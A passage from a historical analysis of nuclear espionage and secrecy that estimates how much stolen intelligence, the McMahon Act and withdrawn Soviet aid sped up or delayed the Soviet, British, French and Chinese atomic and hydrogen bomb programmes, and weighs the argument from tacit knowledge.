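The debris showed that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August. From the amount of plutonium-241 in it, the chemist Albert Ghiorso concluded that the Soviet reactor had been running for about a year. This isotope forms when plutonium-239 absorbs two more neutrons, so its share grows the longer the fuel stays in a reactor. The Soviet reactor had started 14 months before the test.

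Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The Soviets had kept the test secret from the public for 25 days, but an American air filter had detected it after 5. CIA analysts writing broader assessments were so cut off from the scientific work that on 20 September they issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Americans kept their detection method secret for many years, but spies at the British embassy in Washington soon told the Soviets about it.

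### Estimates of the time that spying saved

Burr, citing the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, says that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) says the spies together saved them about two years "according to some estimates". These figures are similar partly because writers have repeated one another, and few explain how they got their number.

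Two earlier estimates came from physicists. In a 1987 review for the London Review of Books, the biochemist Max Perutz reported that the former head of an East German nuclear institute credited Fuchs alone with saving the Soviets two years. Soviet physicists had told Rudolf Peierls, who hired Fuchs in Birmingham, that the saving was between one and two years. Perutz distrusted all such figures because research does not advance steadily towards a solution. One wrong measurement had helped to stop the Germans from ever starting a reactor, and a similar mistake might have delayed the Soviets by many more years. He is right that the possible range is wide. But the Germans dropped graphite and kept to that decision in a small, poorly supported project, while after August 1945 Kurchatov had the resources to try several approaches and check every result.

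Soviet veterans have mostly argued that espionage had a smaller effect. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) reject the claim that intelligence officers, rather than physicists, were responsible for the first Soviet bomb. Vladimir Barkovsky, who had run technical espionage in London during the war, agreed with them at the reunion in 1996. He thought intelligence had saved time, but only because competent scientists could interpret it, and said that the Soviets had solved the scientific problems themselves. His view carries some weight because he had good reason to exaggerate his own service's role, although Reed and Kramish suspect he was being polite to his hosts. They give less credence to scientists who said they had worked without foreign intelligence, because the few who saw the stolen papers seemed to their subordinates to be guessing right every time.

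### Testing the estimates

The model F = max(K, M) + A helps to check these claims. K is about the autumn of 1945, by which time the Soviets had the full implosion design. M is the end of June 1949, when they had enough plutonium, and A is the two months they then took to assemble and test the bomb. They therefore had the stolen design more than three and a half years before they had the plutonium to use it. The design saved time only if one of their own would not have been ready by the end of June 1949.

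Los Alamos took about 22 months to go from Neddermeyer's proposal of implosion in April 1943 to a settled design in February 1945. The table applies that figure to a hypothetical Soviet project without spies. In every case, plutonium becomes available in June 1949.

| Work on implosion starts | Time needed | Design ready | Test | Time the theft saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1946 | 22 months | November 1947 | August 1949 | None |
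| January 1946 | 44 months | September 1949 | November 1949 | 3 months |
| January 1949 | 22 months | November 1950 | January 1951 | 17 months |

If Soviet designers had worked half as fast as Los Alamos, they would have lost only three months. The problem in the last row could have delayed them longer. The Americans ruled out a plutonium gun only after they had samples made in a reactor, where plutonium-240 builds up. The Soviets got their first plutonium from the production reactor around the beginning of 1949. Had they planned on a gun until then, they would have had to start the design again when the plutonium was nearly ready. Fuchs confessed that he told them about the problem in 1945.

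Soviet physicists might well have foreseen the trouble with plutonium-240 anyway, because it comes from spontaneous fission, which Flyorov and Petrzhak had discovered in uranium. The Pennsylvania radar physicists had also arrived at implosion by early 1946, though with some help from conversation. A Soviet project with far more people and an urgent reason to look would probably have had the idea within a year or two, so the first two rows are likelier than the third.

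The bomb that the Soviets tested on 24 September 1951 is the best evidence of how good their designers were. By Reed and Kramish's account, they began work on it once they had the copy of the American bomb. It had half the diameter of the 1949 bomb and two-thirds of the weight, used less fissile material and yielded 40 kilotons, about twice as much. They developed it in roughly two years, close to the 22 months assumed in the table. They had the advantage of having studied the American design for four years and measured a real explosion. But designers who could improve on that design so quickly could probably have produced a cruder one of their own before the plutonium was ready.

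### What the spies did for the plants

If the stolen bomb design saved the Soviets little time, most of the time saved by espionage must have come from other intelligence. Ord reports that the historian Richard Rhodes puts the total saving at two years, mainly because the Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943. Without spies, they would have learned of it in August 1945 from the Smyth Report, a published guide that their engineers later used as a checklist and primer.

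Those 29 months advanced the Soviet project by less than 29 months. The project lacked enough uranium for even an experimental reactor until the summer of 1945, and it lacked Stalin's full support until Hiroshima. Before then, the Soviets could only prepare. They made their first kilogram of uranium metal in the autumn of 1944 and began designing the production reactor in the spring of 1945. Starting that work after Hiroshima might have delayed them by several months, perhaps a year. The warning about reactor poisoning may have saved more time, because a reactor built without enough margin would have shut itself down and needed rebuilding or more fuel.

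The claim that espionage saved the Soviets about one year is easier to defend than the claim that it saved two. Two years, the top of the usual range, requires either that they would otherwise have overlooked implosion until 1949 or that they could have used the early news about plutonium much better than their uranium stocks allowed. Kurchatov also credited the uranium from Germany with saving a year, and spies seem to have had little to do with finding it. Reed and Kramish say that good intelligence led the Soviets to it, but Kikoin remembered receiving no guidance from the foreign service, and the search relied on a bookkeeper and a process of elimination.

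If the United States had published everything in August 1945, down to the plant drawings and operating manuals, the Soviets would have gained almost nothing on the bomb's design. They would have gained something on its manufacture, since Barkovsky said it was virtually impossible to steal the details of fuel reprocessing, metallurgy and weapon fabrication. The chemical plant took six months from receiving its first fuel to produce enough plutonium for a bomb, so a proven process could have saved only part of that time. More time could have been saved on the reactor. According to an uncredited account on the website Weapons and Warfare, problems with it delayed the test by 18 months against the original timetable. American manuals would have prevented some of these problems, but the Soviets would still have had to mine the uranium, purify the graphite and build the reactor. Post-war secrecy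 therefore probably delayed the first Soviet test by some months, and by more than a year only if missing American know-how caused most of the trouble with the reactor.

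## The hydrogen bomb in the United States and the Soviet Union, 1946–1955

The Soviet Union had the stolen design of the atomic bomb years before it had the plutonium to build one, so its first test is poor evidence of what Soviet physicists could have discovered alone. The hydrogen bomb is better evidence. American physicists had the decisive idea in early 1951, nearly five years after Fuchs left Los Alamos and a year after his arrest. Soviet physicists reached it in the spring of 1954.

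### The Super, the layered bomb and the two-stage bomb

Hydrogen bombs get part of their energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. The basic fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. It is sometimes mixed with tritium, an even heavier form that has to be made in reactors. Fusion needs such high temperatures that designers use an atomic bomb to start it.

Edward Teller's original design, known as the Super, was a long cylinder of liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb at one end. The explosion would ignite the nearest fuel, and the burning would spread along the cylinder, so a longer cylinder would make a bigger bomb. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that the design was very unlikely to work. According to *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews 1990), igniting the fuel would take far more tritium than Teller had assumed, and a reactor that made one kilogram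 of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Even if the deuterium ignited, it would probably lose heat faster than it produced it.

A layered bomb has shells of fusion fuel and uranium around an atomic core, and ordinary explosives squeeze the whole ball. The fusion reactions release neutrons that split more uranium. The design works, but ordinary explosives cannot squeeze a very large ball hard enough, which limits the bomb's power. Teller proposed a version in August 1946 and called it the Alarm Clock. The Soviet version was the Sloika, named after a layered pastry.

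A two-stage bomb keeps the atomic bomb and the fusion fuel apart inside a heavy casing. Radiation from the atomic explosion compresses the fuel far more than ordinary explosives could, and compressed fuel burns before its heat can escape. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) explain in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that designers can make such a bomb almost as powerful as they like.

Part of this idea dates from 1946. In April, Fuchs attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos. On 28 May, he and the mathematician John von Neumann applied for a secret patent on a new way of igniting it, in which radiation from an atomic bomb would heat and compress a small amount of fuel. They meant only to ignite the Super, but Goncharov (1997), a physicist who worked on the first Soviet two-stage bomb, treats their method as the prototype of the two-stage design in *Milestones in the History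 of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*.

In January 1951 Ulam thought of using the shock from an atomic bomb to compress a separate mass of fuel. Teller proposed using the radiation instead, and they described both methods in a joint report on 9 March. The United States tested the idea on 1 November 1952 with a device called Mike. It exploded with the force of more than ten million tons of TNT, but its refrigeration equipment made it far too heavy to use as a weapon.

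Hans Bethe and Edward Teller disagreed even before the test about whether Fuchs could have given this away. Gorelik (2020) quotes both in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*. In May 1952 Bethe wrote that the new designs were "almost exactly the opposite" of those of 1946, so Soviet physicists who followed Fuchs would have wasted much effort. Teller replied in August that Fuchs, but not Bethe, had been present when the use of radiation was discussed at the 1946 conference. He called his own discovery "a relatively slight modification" of what was known then.

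### What Soviet physicists did with Fuchs's papers

Soviet records support Teller's account of what Fuchs passed on. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* reports that Fuchs met Feklisov in London on 13 March 1948 and gave him a detailed description of the Super, including the radiation device. De Geer's *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2018) recalls that Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence officer, confirmed that Fuchs had supplied the radiation idea and showed sketches of the patent at the 1996 reunion near Moscow. The idea took more than 21 months to reach the Soviets, who had lost touch with Fuchs for part of that time.

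Stalin received a translation of the stolen papers in April. In June his government ordered a study of whether a hydrogen bomb was possible and set up a new group in Moscow under the physicist Igor Tamm. Its job was to check the work of Yakov Zeldovich, whose group had been studying the Super since 1946. Zeldovich was allowed to read the stolen papers, but Tamm's group was not.

Within months Tamm's group had two important ideas of its own. In September and October 1948 Andrei Sakharov thought of the layered bomb. That December Vitaly Ginzburg suggested using lithium-6, which led to a solid fuel made of lithium-6 and deuterium that needed no refrigeration. Teller had thought of both earlier. A Soviet intelligence report of October 1947 had mentioned lithium, but Ginzburg had no access to it. He at first valued lithium-6 for the heat it would release and only later for the tritium it would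 produce, which suggests he was not working from a hint.

Soviet secrecy hindered Ginzburg's work. He needed to know how readily deuterium and tritium fuse. Spies had sent Moscow that information in 1945, but nobody had given it to him, and his guess was dozens of times too low. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm see the data. Officials objected to showing the documents to "extra" people, and on 27 April they sent the figures without naming the source. The American journal *Physical Review* had published similar figures twelve days earlier.

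The radiation idea had even less effect. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, takes the explanation from a report that Khariton wrote in December 1950. Soviet designers thought the shock from an atomic bomb could ignite the Super more simply, so they kept Fuchs's device as a backup and did no calculations on it. They did not give up the Super until December 1953, about three years after the Americans established that it would not work. Bethe had therefore been right that Fuchs's information would mislead them. But the information had also prompted the government to create Tamm's group, and so contributed indirectly to the layered bomb.

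Gorelik thinks Sakharov would have seen the value of the radiation idea at once, but that Beria kept it from him by refusing to share the papers. Goncharov's account makes this less certain. He writes that Beria had the 1948 papers sent to Tamm's institute for Tamm to read in March 1950, and suggests that Sakharov had heard about schemes for igniting the Super by mid-1949. If so, Soviet physicists had access to the idea but missed its importance, as the Americans had for almost five years.

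Fuchs's papers had led only to a feasibility study. The Soviet government decided to build a hydrogen bomb after President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the American work would continue. A Soviet committee met within four days, and the formal order followed on 26 February. As in August 1945, the leadership did more in response to a public event than it had in response to stolen papers.

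### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The Soviet Union tested its layered bomb on 12 August 1953. It had the force of 400,000 tons of TNT, and an aircraft could carry it. In *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990), Bethe argued that the Soviet Union lagged the United States by three years, measured between tests of corresponding designs. Many writers have put the lag at less than a year because the August test came nine months after Mike, but Bethe rejected that comparison because the Soviet device had only one stage.

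Bethe's comparison is the right one for dating the two-stage idea, but the layered bomb was more than the dead end that American experts often considered it. On 14 January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov sent Khariton a sketch of a heavy box with an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a layered bomb at the other. They expected hot gas from the atomic explosion to compress the device at the other end. They ignored the stage in which most of the energy was still radiation, writing that "we disregard the first period". In March and April they and their colleagues realised that the radiation itself could compress the fuel. Sakharov later called this the third idea, after the layers and the lithium fuel.

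The Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955. It released 1.6 megatons, after the designers had halved its power to protect people living nearby.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation device for lighting the Super | May 1946 | March 1948, from Fuchs | 21 months |
| Layered bomb proposed | August 1946 | September–October 1948 | About 2 years |
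| Lithium-6 proposed as fuel | September 1947 | December 1948 | 15 months |
| Two-stage bomb using radiation proposed | March 1951 | March–April 1954 | 3 years |
| First two-stage test | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| First two-stage test with lithium fuel | March 1954 | November 1955 | Nearly 21 months |
| First two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | November 1955 | None; 6 months ahead |

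The United States and the Soviet Union each took about 20 months to get from the idea of a two-stage bomb to a test. The Soviet test came three years after the American one because the Soviet Union had the idea three years later.

### Fallout from the 1952 test

Bethe wrote in 1952 that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project followed the same course as the American one. When it did, he suspected that Soviet physicists had learned something from the American test.

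Hirsch and Mathews developed this hypothesis. When a bomb compresses its fuel strongly, the neutrons inside become so dense that a uranium nucleus can absorb many of them in quick succession and turn into a much heavier element. Scientists discovered einsteinium and fermium in the debris from Mike. A rival who collected such debris could have worked out that the fuel had burned under great compression. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the Soviets would have needed about three years to interpret the debris and build a bomb.

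Some officials had worried beforehand that the Mike test would help the Soviets, and Vannevar Bush urged the Secretary of State to postpone it partly for that reason. Soviet tests also revealed information through their fallout. In 1953 a panel that included Bethe concluded from it that the Soviet layered bomb was not a two-stage design, and Bethe later said that British scientists had learned about compression from Soviet debris.

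But Soviet physicists already knew about compression. In January 1949 Sakharov had suggested using a separate plutonium explosion to squeeze a layered bomb, and Goncharov says the search for a practical way to do it began in 1952, before Mike. They lacked the idea of using radiation, and the clues that Hirsch and Mathews describe would have revealed the compression but not its cause.

The Soviet leadership also seems to have misunderstood Mike. A month after the test, Beria told Kurchatov that the Americans had apparently tested something like the layered bomb, and ordered every effort to finish the Soviet one. More than a year later, Zeldovich and Sakharov were still disregarding the radiation.

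When a Soviet physics journal published a translation of Hirsch and Mathews's article in 1991, its editors hoped the weapons designers would respond. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov replied five years later in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996), after the authorities had lifted some restrictions. They had an interest in claiming credit for their own work, so the January 1954 memo is stronger evidence. Zeldovich and Sakharov wrote it for Khariton and had no reason to hide what they knew.

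### Six pages lost on a train

In January 1953, a few months after Mike, congressional staff sent six pages on the crucial ideas behind the hydrogen bomb to John Wheeler, a physicist who ran a hydrogen bomb project at Princeton. He was helping them with a history meant to show that opponents of the bomb had held it back. Wheeler lost the pages on a train, where someone could have picked them up. Wellerstein (2019), in *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues*, reconstructs the loss from the FBI's files.

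The six pages were classified "secret", so they did not need the armed guard required to deliver "top secret" material such as the full history. Wheeler took them on an overnight train to Washington on 6 January and read them in his berth. In the morning he left an envelope in the toilet and climbed onto a washstand to watch the next occupant through a grating. He recovered the envelope, but the pages were missing, along with the smaller envelope that held them, which he thought he had put inside.

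The FBI had the carriage taken apart and tried to trace the passengers. It concluded that Wheeler had probably failed to put the pages back after reading them and that they had gone out with the rubbish, but it could not rule out a spy. According to Wheeler, a reader would have learned from the pages that compression was useful and that radiation was a way to achieve it, the two things the Soviets were missing.

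Wheeler still had the other classified document from the same envelope, which a thief would probably have taken too. Soviet decisions over the next year also make it unlikely that the pages reached Moscow. In November 1953 the Soviet government ordered a more powerful single-stage bomb, and work on the Super continued until December. The memo of January 1954, a year after the train journey, proposed compression, but not by radiation.

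Other leaks are harder to exclude. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a Soviet agent asked Fuchs in 1947 about "the tritium bomb", which made Fuchs think Moscow had other sources. It probably did, since it had been receiving reports on the Super since 1945, but nobody could have passed on the 1951 idea in 1947. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman later claimed in a book that a spy at Los Alamos had supplied the secret. Historians considered the case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008).

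Such a spy's information would have had to reach the designers between mid-January and April 1954, or have gone unused until then. Wellerstein and Geist give two more reasons for doubt. Even after developing their own two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way. And the Soviet security services, which have boasted about their other atomic spies, would have had good reason to credit a spy instead of Sakharov once he became a dissident.

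### What the Soviets learned from Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Bravo, the most powerful bomb it ever tested. Goncharov says reports of the explosion convinced Soviet designers that the Americans had an effective design. The Soviet designers had just abandoned the Super and were beginning to understand the limits of a single-stage layered bomb, so they concluded that the American bomb must have two stages. They had already sketched a two-stage bomb but seriously doubted it would work. Within two months they found the idea they needed to make it work.

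This proved it could be done, which helped the Soviets because they had already ruled out most of the alternatives. Mike had proved it too, but when Beria heard about that test, the Soviets were still working on the Super, and he took Mike for a layered bomb. The American physicist Herbert York thought the Soviets would very probably have built their two-stage bomb much later without the American tests. He had fallout in mind, but news of the explosions could have had much the same effect.

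Sakharov recalled in his memoirs, quoted in Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, that several people had the third idea at about the same time. That fits a group of well-prepared physicists who had just learned that the problem had a solution. Independent work prompted by Bravo is therefore the most likely explanation, although it was not wholly free of American influence. Zeldovich had read Fuchs's account of the radiation device and may have remembered it. Nobody can trace exactly how the idea arose, because work moved so fast that spring that the earliest known report on the new principle dates from August.

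### How much time secrecy bought

Unlike with the atomic bomb, Soviet designers had the materials for the two-stage bomb before they knew how to design it. By the spring of 1954 they had atomic bombs, lithium fuel, and methods of calculation they had developed for the layered bomb.

If the United States had published the Teller–Ulam report in March 1951, and the Soviets had taken the same 20 months they later needed, they would have tested their first two-stage bomb in November 1952, three years earlier than they did. But they only began organising production of lithium fuel in 1950 and first tested a bomb that used it in August 1953. If they could not have had the fuel sooner, secrecy delayed them by 27 months. They would also have had less experience with the calculations in 1951, so about two years is a safer estimate of the delay than three.

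The United States gained less military advantage than that delay suggests. Mike was too heavy for an aircraft to carry, and the Americans did not have enough lithium-6 for a practical weapon until the spring of 1954. By then the Soviet Union had already tested a layered bomb that could destroy a city.

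## Britain, France and China without American help, 1946–1968

The United States kept its bomb designs from its allies as well as from the Soviet Union. Britain had helped to design the atomic bomb but lost access to the work in 1946. A few French scientists had played minor roles in the wartime project before returning to France, which the Americans did not intend to help. China relied on the Soviet Union, which withdrew its support in 1959 and 1960. All three countries went on to build atomic bombs and then hydrogen bombs.

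### Britain after the McMahon Act

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States on theory. Ord reports that the American project went two years without considering a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons. British scientists then explained that a bomb using slow neutrons would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had split. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the two governments agreed to pool their work, and more than twenty British scientists joined Los Alamos.

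Britain lost its nuclear partnership with the United States partly because the agreement behind it was secret. Congress did not know about the agreement when it drafted the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after Senator Brien McMahon, who proposed it. The bill acquired its severe secrecy clause only in April, in committee, according to Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013). The Act took effect on 1 January 1947 and ended nuclear cooperation with every other country. The UK Defence Journal reports that McMahon apologised to Churchill in the early 1950s and told him that the Act would never have happened if people had known of the agreement.

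In January 1947, the British government decided to build its own bomb. The British scientists had left their papers at Los Alamos but could write down what they remembered. According to a chapter by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in *Knowing Machines*, they compiled a manual that they hoped would let Britain copy the Nagasaki bomb without repeating the American work. James Tuck, who had worked on the implosion design, wrote detailed notes that remain unpublished, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Klaus Fuchs was the most useful contributor. He remembered the project exceptionally well because of his spying, and he had also taken documents.

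The British group could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but knew much less about how to make it. Nobody in the group knew what kind of crucible would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. They had to work out the chemistry of polonium, which was needed for the device at the bomb's centre, and repeat experiments whose numerical results they had left in America. They had trouble even with the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeeze the core, although they were confident they understood them. The charges shrank unevenly in their moulds, and no casting method prevented this.

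In November 1944 planners imagined a post-war atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people for both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the bomb.

The British also ended up with a different weapon. They thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete bomb and wanted to finish assembling it in flight, but then worried that the crew might set off a chain reaction by accident. In September 1950 William Penney, who led the project, changed the design of the core. In mid-1951 the team changed it again, leaving a gap around the core so that the heavy shell outside could gather speed before striking it. The new version squeezed the plutonium harder but was less tolerant of badly shaped explosives. The team filled the spaces between the charges with adhesive tape, but trials did not show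 that the remaining flaws were small enough until the summer of 1952. Britain exploded the bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

The British government decided to build a hydrogen bomb in 1954. Its first two-stage device, tested in May 1957, yielded about 300 kilotons, well below what its designers had hoped. A revised one yielded 1.8 megatons that November, three years and four months after the decision. The United States resumed its help in 1958, after Britain had developed a hydrogen bomb on its own. Congress allowed the US government to share weapon designs with allies that had made substantial progress independently, and the two countries signed an agreement that July. Britain then adopted an American warhead in place of its own designs.

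### France, with plutonium chemists but no bomb designers

Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, the physicists from Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, spent part of the war on the reactor project in Canada. So did the chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had studied plutonium with the Americans in Chicago. Kowarski led the construction of the first Canadian reactor and then helped build the first French one, which started in December 1948. Goldschmidt's team extracted France's first plutonium the following year. They knew how to make bomb material, but none of the three had worked on designing a weapon.

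For several years the obstacle in France was political. Many politicians opposed a bomb, and many people assumed only a superpower could build one. The British test of 1952 weakened that assumption, MacKenzie notes, and in 1954 the French government committed itself to developing nuclear weapons. It opened two research centres in 1955, one for nuclear materials and the other for explosives. The project had more than 750 staff in 1957, not counting those making plutonium, and three times as many two years later. France tested a plutonium implosion bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. MacKenzie found no sign that its designers had tried to copy anyone else's design.

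The hydrogen bomb took France another eight and a half years. By the time they succeeded, French physicists knew that four other countries had built one, but for much of this period their search had little support from their superiors. President de Gaulle demanded results in 1966. According to Pierre Billaud, one of the designers, his colleague Michel Carayol proposed in April 1967 using radiation from the first stage to compress the second. The laboratory had several competing ideas and did not at first give Carayol's priority. That September William Cook, who had directed the British hydrogen bomb work, reportedly passed on a hint pointing to the same solution through the French embassy in London. France tested a two-stage bomb on 24 August 1968.

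If this account is right, the French learned from the hint which of their own ideas to pursue. It probably saved them months, since they already had the idea and tested a bomb eleven months after the hint. Without it, they might have spent much longer on the alternatives.

### China and the missing prototype

China began its nuclear weapons programme on 15 January 1955, according to Zhang (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Between 1955 and 1958 it signed six agreements with the Soviet Union. The Wilson Center lists uranium mining, student training, a research reactor and a cyclotron among the subjects they covered. The Soviets also gave China design data for a uranium enrichment plant and trained thousands of engineers. In 1957 they promised a prototype atomic bomb, and in mid-1958 a Soviet delegation explained how to make a weapon, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

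In *Between Aid and Restriction*, Shen and Xia attribute this generosity to Nikita Khrushchev's need for Mao's support in a power struggle in Moscow. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 alarmed the Soviet leaders. In June 1959 Khrushchev withdrew the promise of a prototype, and by August 1960 all the Soviet specialists working on the weapons programme had gone home. Chinese scientists remembered the two bomb designers among them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". But the two left shredded papers on implosion that the Chinese could still read.

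China chose a uranium implosion bomb, whereas the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all started with plutonium. Several hundred thousand people took part in the project, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to prospect for uranium and refine it. The designers struggled with the explosive lenses, the materials for the device that starts the reaction, and bubbles in the uranium castings. They tested a 22-kiloton bomb on 16 October 1964.

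China tested its hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic explosion, with a yield of 3.3 megatons. It built the bomb without foreign help, but the work took longer than that interval suggests. Zhang dates the start of the research to less than seven years before the test, so the physicists had begun about four years before the first atomic explosion. At one point they desperately searched foreign newspapers for details of how a hydrogen bomb worked. China held two preparatory tests in 1966, and the second, in December, tried out the two-stage principle at reduced power.

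### What the loss of help cost

| State | Decision | First fission test | First two-stage test | Help received | Help withdrawn or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | May 1957; first full success in November | Scientists' experience at Los Alamos | American cooperation, 1946–58 |
| France | 1954 | February 1960 | August 1968 | Wartime experience with reactors and plutonium; reported British hint in 1967 | American weapon designs |
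| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | December 1966, at reduced power; full power in June 1967 | Soviet training, reactor and enrichment designs | Prototype bomb, 1959; all specialists by August 1960 |

Britain had the most experience of weapon design and took five years and nine months from deciding to build a bomb to testing a fission device. France had no such experience and took a little over five years. China had the most official help and took nearly ten. The times in the table are therefore not a reliable measure of how much help sped up a country's work.

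The comparison fails because the starting dates mark different stages of progress. France already had a reactor and some plutonium when it committed itself to a bomb, while Britain had neither in January 1947. Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* records a British reactor starting in July 1948, five months before the first French one. Measured from these reactor starts, Britain took a little over four years to test a bomb and France took more than eleven. The countries also differed in wealth and in how badly their governments wanted the bomb. Other parts of the British state refused to release skilled staff to Penney's project, a problem Kurchatov did not have once Stalin had given the Soviet project top priority.

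The American timetable gives a rough upper limit on how long the lack of American help delayed Britain. The United States tested a bomb 34 months after General Groves took charge in September 1942. If Britain had matched that pace with full American help from January 1947, it would have tested a bomb in November 1949, almost three years earlier than it did. Britain was far poorer and no longer at war, so the real delay was probably much shorter. Plutonium supply was one of the problems that the British solved only in the last year, so a complete set of bomb drawings would not have brought the test forward by much. American advice on building reactors and handling plutonium would have helped more. This limit applies only if Britain still had to make its own plutonium. An ally that supplied plutonium or finished bombs could have saved it nearly the whole wait.

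The Soviet withdrawal deprived China of a prototype bomb and of the engineers who were helping with its enrichment plant. The plant first produced bomb-grade uranium in January 1964, nine months before the test. If the prototype had arrived in 1959, China would have had a design but no uranium for it, so under the model F = max(K, M) + A, losing the prototype delayed the test by at most nine months. Losing the engineers may have caused a longer delay, because uranium was the bottleneck, but there is no comparable figure for how soon they would have finished the plant.

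Soviet leaders claimed that their aid had shortened the Chinese programme by at least 15 years. If so, China would otherwise have needed about 25 years to do what Britain and France did in five or six. Even though China was much poorer, the figure is hard to believe, and the Soviet leaders had an interest in overstating it. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues instead that the aid hindered the programme in the longer term, because the Soviets failed to deliver some of what they had promised and were vague about the rest. Shen and Xia's view, that the aid laid the foundation of the Chinese programme, fits the evidence better. China enriched its uranium in a plant that began with Soviet designs.

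Ranked by how quickly they went from a fission bomb to a two-stage hydrogen bomb, the countries fall in almost the reverse of the order that access to American work would predict. The United States took more than seven years, Britain five, China under three, and France, which had a British hint, eight and a half. China had started its hydrogen bomb research early and given it high priority, while France had done neither.

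### The argument from tacit knowledge

All of these programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project, although each knew from the start that a bomb was possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, explain this partly by tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by doing the work rather than from documents. If building a bomb depends on such skills, a state with fissile material and a detailed diagram must still acquire them, and there is no reason in principle why that should be easier for a later programme than for the first. They conclude that if all design stopped and no new generation learned the craft, people would have to reinvent nuclear weapons, even if they had the old documents.

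Physicists had underestimated this part of the work from the beginning. Edward Teller recalled, according to The Independent, that Eugene Wigner had advised him against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories told MacKenzie and Spinardi about the judgement the work still required decades later. In one American warhead, engineers joined metal parts with a bond that no instrument could check without destroying it, so they relied on someone watching the surface turn shiny and then slightly hazy. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory handled 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system, many about whether a part with a nick or scratch was still good enough to use.

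American officials said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked, yet Pakistani engineers took several years to master implosion. One official remarked that having a design did not guarantee success on the first try.

Britain is the natural test of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because it had both a description of the bomb and people who had helped to build one. Their argument implies that such a country would still have to repeat much of the work, and that its copy would come out different. The first prediction held, and the best evidence is the trouble with the lenses, which the British believed they understood but still had to learn to make by trial and error. But not everything they repeated was tacit. They had left numerical results from experiments at Los Alamos, and a single folder of those results could have spared them from repeating the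 experiments.

The second prediction did less well than it appears to. The British bomb differed from the American one mainly because the British had decided it was dangerous to take off with a complete weapon. This change of requirements does not show that they would have failed to build the American design.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, comes closer to a controlled experiment. It opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents and to American fissile material, but relations between the two laboratories were bad and few of its staff had designed a weapon before. Its first two bombs failed in 1953, the first so weak that it left its tower standing. Livermore had no success until March 1955. But it had deliberately chosen an untried material, uranium hydride, which may explain the failures as much as inexperience does.

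MacKenzie and Spinardi concede several points against their argument. The foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded with their first test, which counts against the view that designers can learn only from other designers. Many of the people they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and so had a reason to stress how much testing had taught them. Every programme except Livermore had to make its fissile material while it designed the bomb, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. They also think that tacit knowledge matters less for turning an atomic bomb into a hydrogen bomb. Later programmes could buy machines that did what skilled workers had once done by hand. Iraq bought many of these machines but still had not finished a bomb by 1991, partly because it was short of skilled people.

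Tacit knowledge also makes it harder to estimate what classification achieves. A skill that nobody can write down stays with the people who have it whether or not their papers are secret, so classifying documents does not cause the resulting delay. The McMahon Act barred Americans from sending papers to Britain, but it also kept British engineers away from the Americans who could have shown them how to cast an explosive lens, and that probably mattered more.

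### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli (2019) extend this reasoning to modern weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. They argue that imitation was fairly easy for industrial countries before the First World War and has become much harder since. An aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, while one of the 2010s had 300,000, and each added component creates new ways for the parts to interfere with one another. The knowledge of how to make them work together is spread across thousands of engineers, so a spy or defector can take only a fraction of it.

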